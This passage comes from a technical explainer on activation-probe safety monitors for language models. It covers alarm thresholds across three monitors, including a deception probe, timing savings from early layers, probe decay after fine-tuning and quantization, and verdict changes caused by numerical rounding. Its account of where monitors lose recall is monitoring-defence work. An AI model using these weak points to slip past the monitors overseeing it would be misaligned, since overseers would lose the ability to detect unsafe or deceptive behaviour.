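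The company can allow for the overlap without estimating a correlation. It converts each monitor's score into the share of normal cases that score at least as high, and keeps the smallest of the three shares for each case. It then sets the cutoff so that 1% of a fresh set of normal cases fall below it. The cutoff is near 0.33% if the alarms are independent and higher if they overlap. The company needs plenty of data for this. With 10,000 normal cases, a monitor with a true rate of 0.33% produces about 33 false alarms, give or take 6.

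The company could instead require two monitors to agree before raising an alarm. If each monitor has an independent alarm rate of 1%, this reduces the total rate to about 0.03%. But it also discards any signal that only one monitor can detect, which defeats the purpose of covering different depths.

Hollinsworth and colleagues count false positives per step of an agent's work and consider them a possible obstacle to realistic use. At 1% per step, a normal session of 50 steps has a 39.5% chance of at least one false alarm if the steps are independent. Alarms within one session probably cluster, so the real figure may be lower, but a company that reviews whole sessions should set its threshold using the false-positive rate per session.

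Some errors cost more than others, and Kramár and colleagues build this into the threshold. They choose the one that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on their validation data:

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weighted error gives a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity. Ignoring the cybersecurity questions, suppose one threshold flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic and misses 20% of attacks, while another flags 2% and misses 8%. Their weighted errors are (50 × 0.1 + 5 × 20)/55 = 1.9% and (50 × 2 + 5 × 8)/55 = 2.5%, so the first threshold is better by this measure, even though it misses more than twice as many attacks. A company more worried about attacks would give missed attacks more weight, and might then choose a different layer.

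### What an early read saves

A monitor at layer 32 of 64 can finish before the model does. Suppose the model takes 6.4 seconds to process a long prompt, or 0.1 seconds per layer, and the monitors themselves take negligible time.

| Monitor | Last layer it needs | Score ready after | Time left in the pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request probe | 32 | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |
| Deception probe, first pass only | 58 | 5.8 s | 0.6 s |
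| Anomaly detector | 64 | 6.4 s | none |

If the request probe stops a prompt, the company saves half the computation for that prompt. But if it stops only 1% of prompts, the total saving is 0.5%. A serving system that can't interrupt a pass halfway saves nothing. The deception probe also requires processing the added question and both answers, which takes extra time.

Reading an early layer saves even less time while the model is writing. At 32 milliseconds per token, reading layer 32 instead of layer 64 gives a warning 16 milliseconds sooner. Reading an earlier token saves much more time. A 500-token response takes 16 seconds, so a monitor that reads the first token can warn almost 16 seconds before the response is complete. ForeSight works this way, even though it uses several layers. Reading an earlier layer is therefore rarely worth even a small loss of recall, unless the monitor has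 to block prompts before the model finishes processing them.

### How probes age

A probe learns a direction in one version of a model, and later training can move that direction. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes at layers 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 of two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new activations.

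Some of the updates quantized the model, which stores its weights less precisely to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. QLoRA applies the same method to a quantized model.

| Update | Probes that lost at least 0.05 AUROC | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three families | 0.8–3.3% | none |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
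| LoRA, merged into the original weights | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Changing the layer would not have avoided the problem. Fine-tuning damaged probes at most depths, while quantization had little effect at any depth. QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers, where a company would probably have placed its first monitor.

The monitored property mattered more. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for prompts a model should refuse. Fine-tuning a model on refusals did little harm to the refusal probes, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily break the monitor for it.

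AUROC understates the practical damage. The median high-stakes probe lost only 0.014 AUROC, but its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. The recall figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 normal examples, so a 1% false positive rate depends on one or two of them.

The information usually survives fine-tuning in a different direction. In 42 cases that Duan checked, retraining the probe on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the loss. A cheaper repair needs no labels. Run the old and new models on the same prompts, fit a map A that turns each new activation into something close to the old one, and give the result to the old probe:

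score = probe(A h_new)

In a test of 216 probes, this repaired all 111 that needed it. Duan's definition of a repair is lenient: the probe only has to recover half the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. A probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would count as repaired at 0.71. The actual results were often much better, and the personal-information probes returned to their original level of about 0.86.

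Duan also trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before the update. When 30% of the probes could be rechecked, choosing them by the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler selection methods did. On a language model it hadn't seen in training, the predictor was only slightly better than a lookup table, so it can be used to order the checks but not to replace them.

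Even a repaired probe may need a new threshold, because its scores can shift without changing their order. According to Liu and colleagues, calibration after a change of model version or safety policy is an open problem. The company in the example should therefore keep a fixed set of normal and harmful conversations, rerun all three monitors on it each time the model is fine-tuned, and compare recall, false alarms and the overlap between the monitors. After quantization, a smaller spot check is probably enough.

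### Numerical noise

Activations can change even when the weights don't, because computers round numbers as they calculate. The rounding depends on the number format and on the batch size, which is how many requests the system processes together. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then tested them with other formats and batch sizes.

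Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points at the last token of the prompt. Khatri used the final-layer probes to count the individual verdicts that changed.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.076% |
| Generated tokens, all cases | up to 2.8% |
| Generated tokens, same text in both runs | 0.12–0.15% |
| Generated tokens, different text | 12.9% |

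Most of the changes during generation come from differences in the generated text. A rounding difference can make the model choose another token, and from then on the probe reads a different response. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size made the two runs diverge by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. This never happened with the more precise 32-bit format.

Depth makes little difference to the noise. Khatri recorded activations after the third layer and at 50%, 75% and 100% depth. At the prompt, the deeper layers were typically only 1.6 times as noisy as the third, so noise is no reason to avoid late layers.

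These probes classified sentiment and spam at an ordinary decision boundary. A safety monitor with a strict threshold may have more or fewer cases near that threshold, so the company should measure how often its own monitor's verdicts change. It can run the same conversations at two batch sizes and count the verdicts that differ, both with the text fixed and with the model writing freely. Without the fixed-text comparison, it might blame the probe or the layer for a change in what the model wrote.
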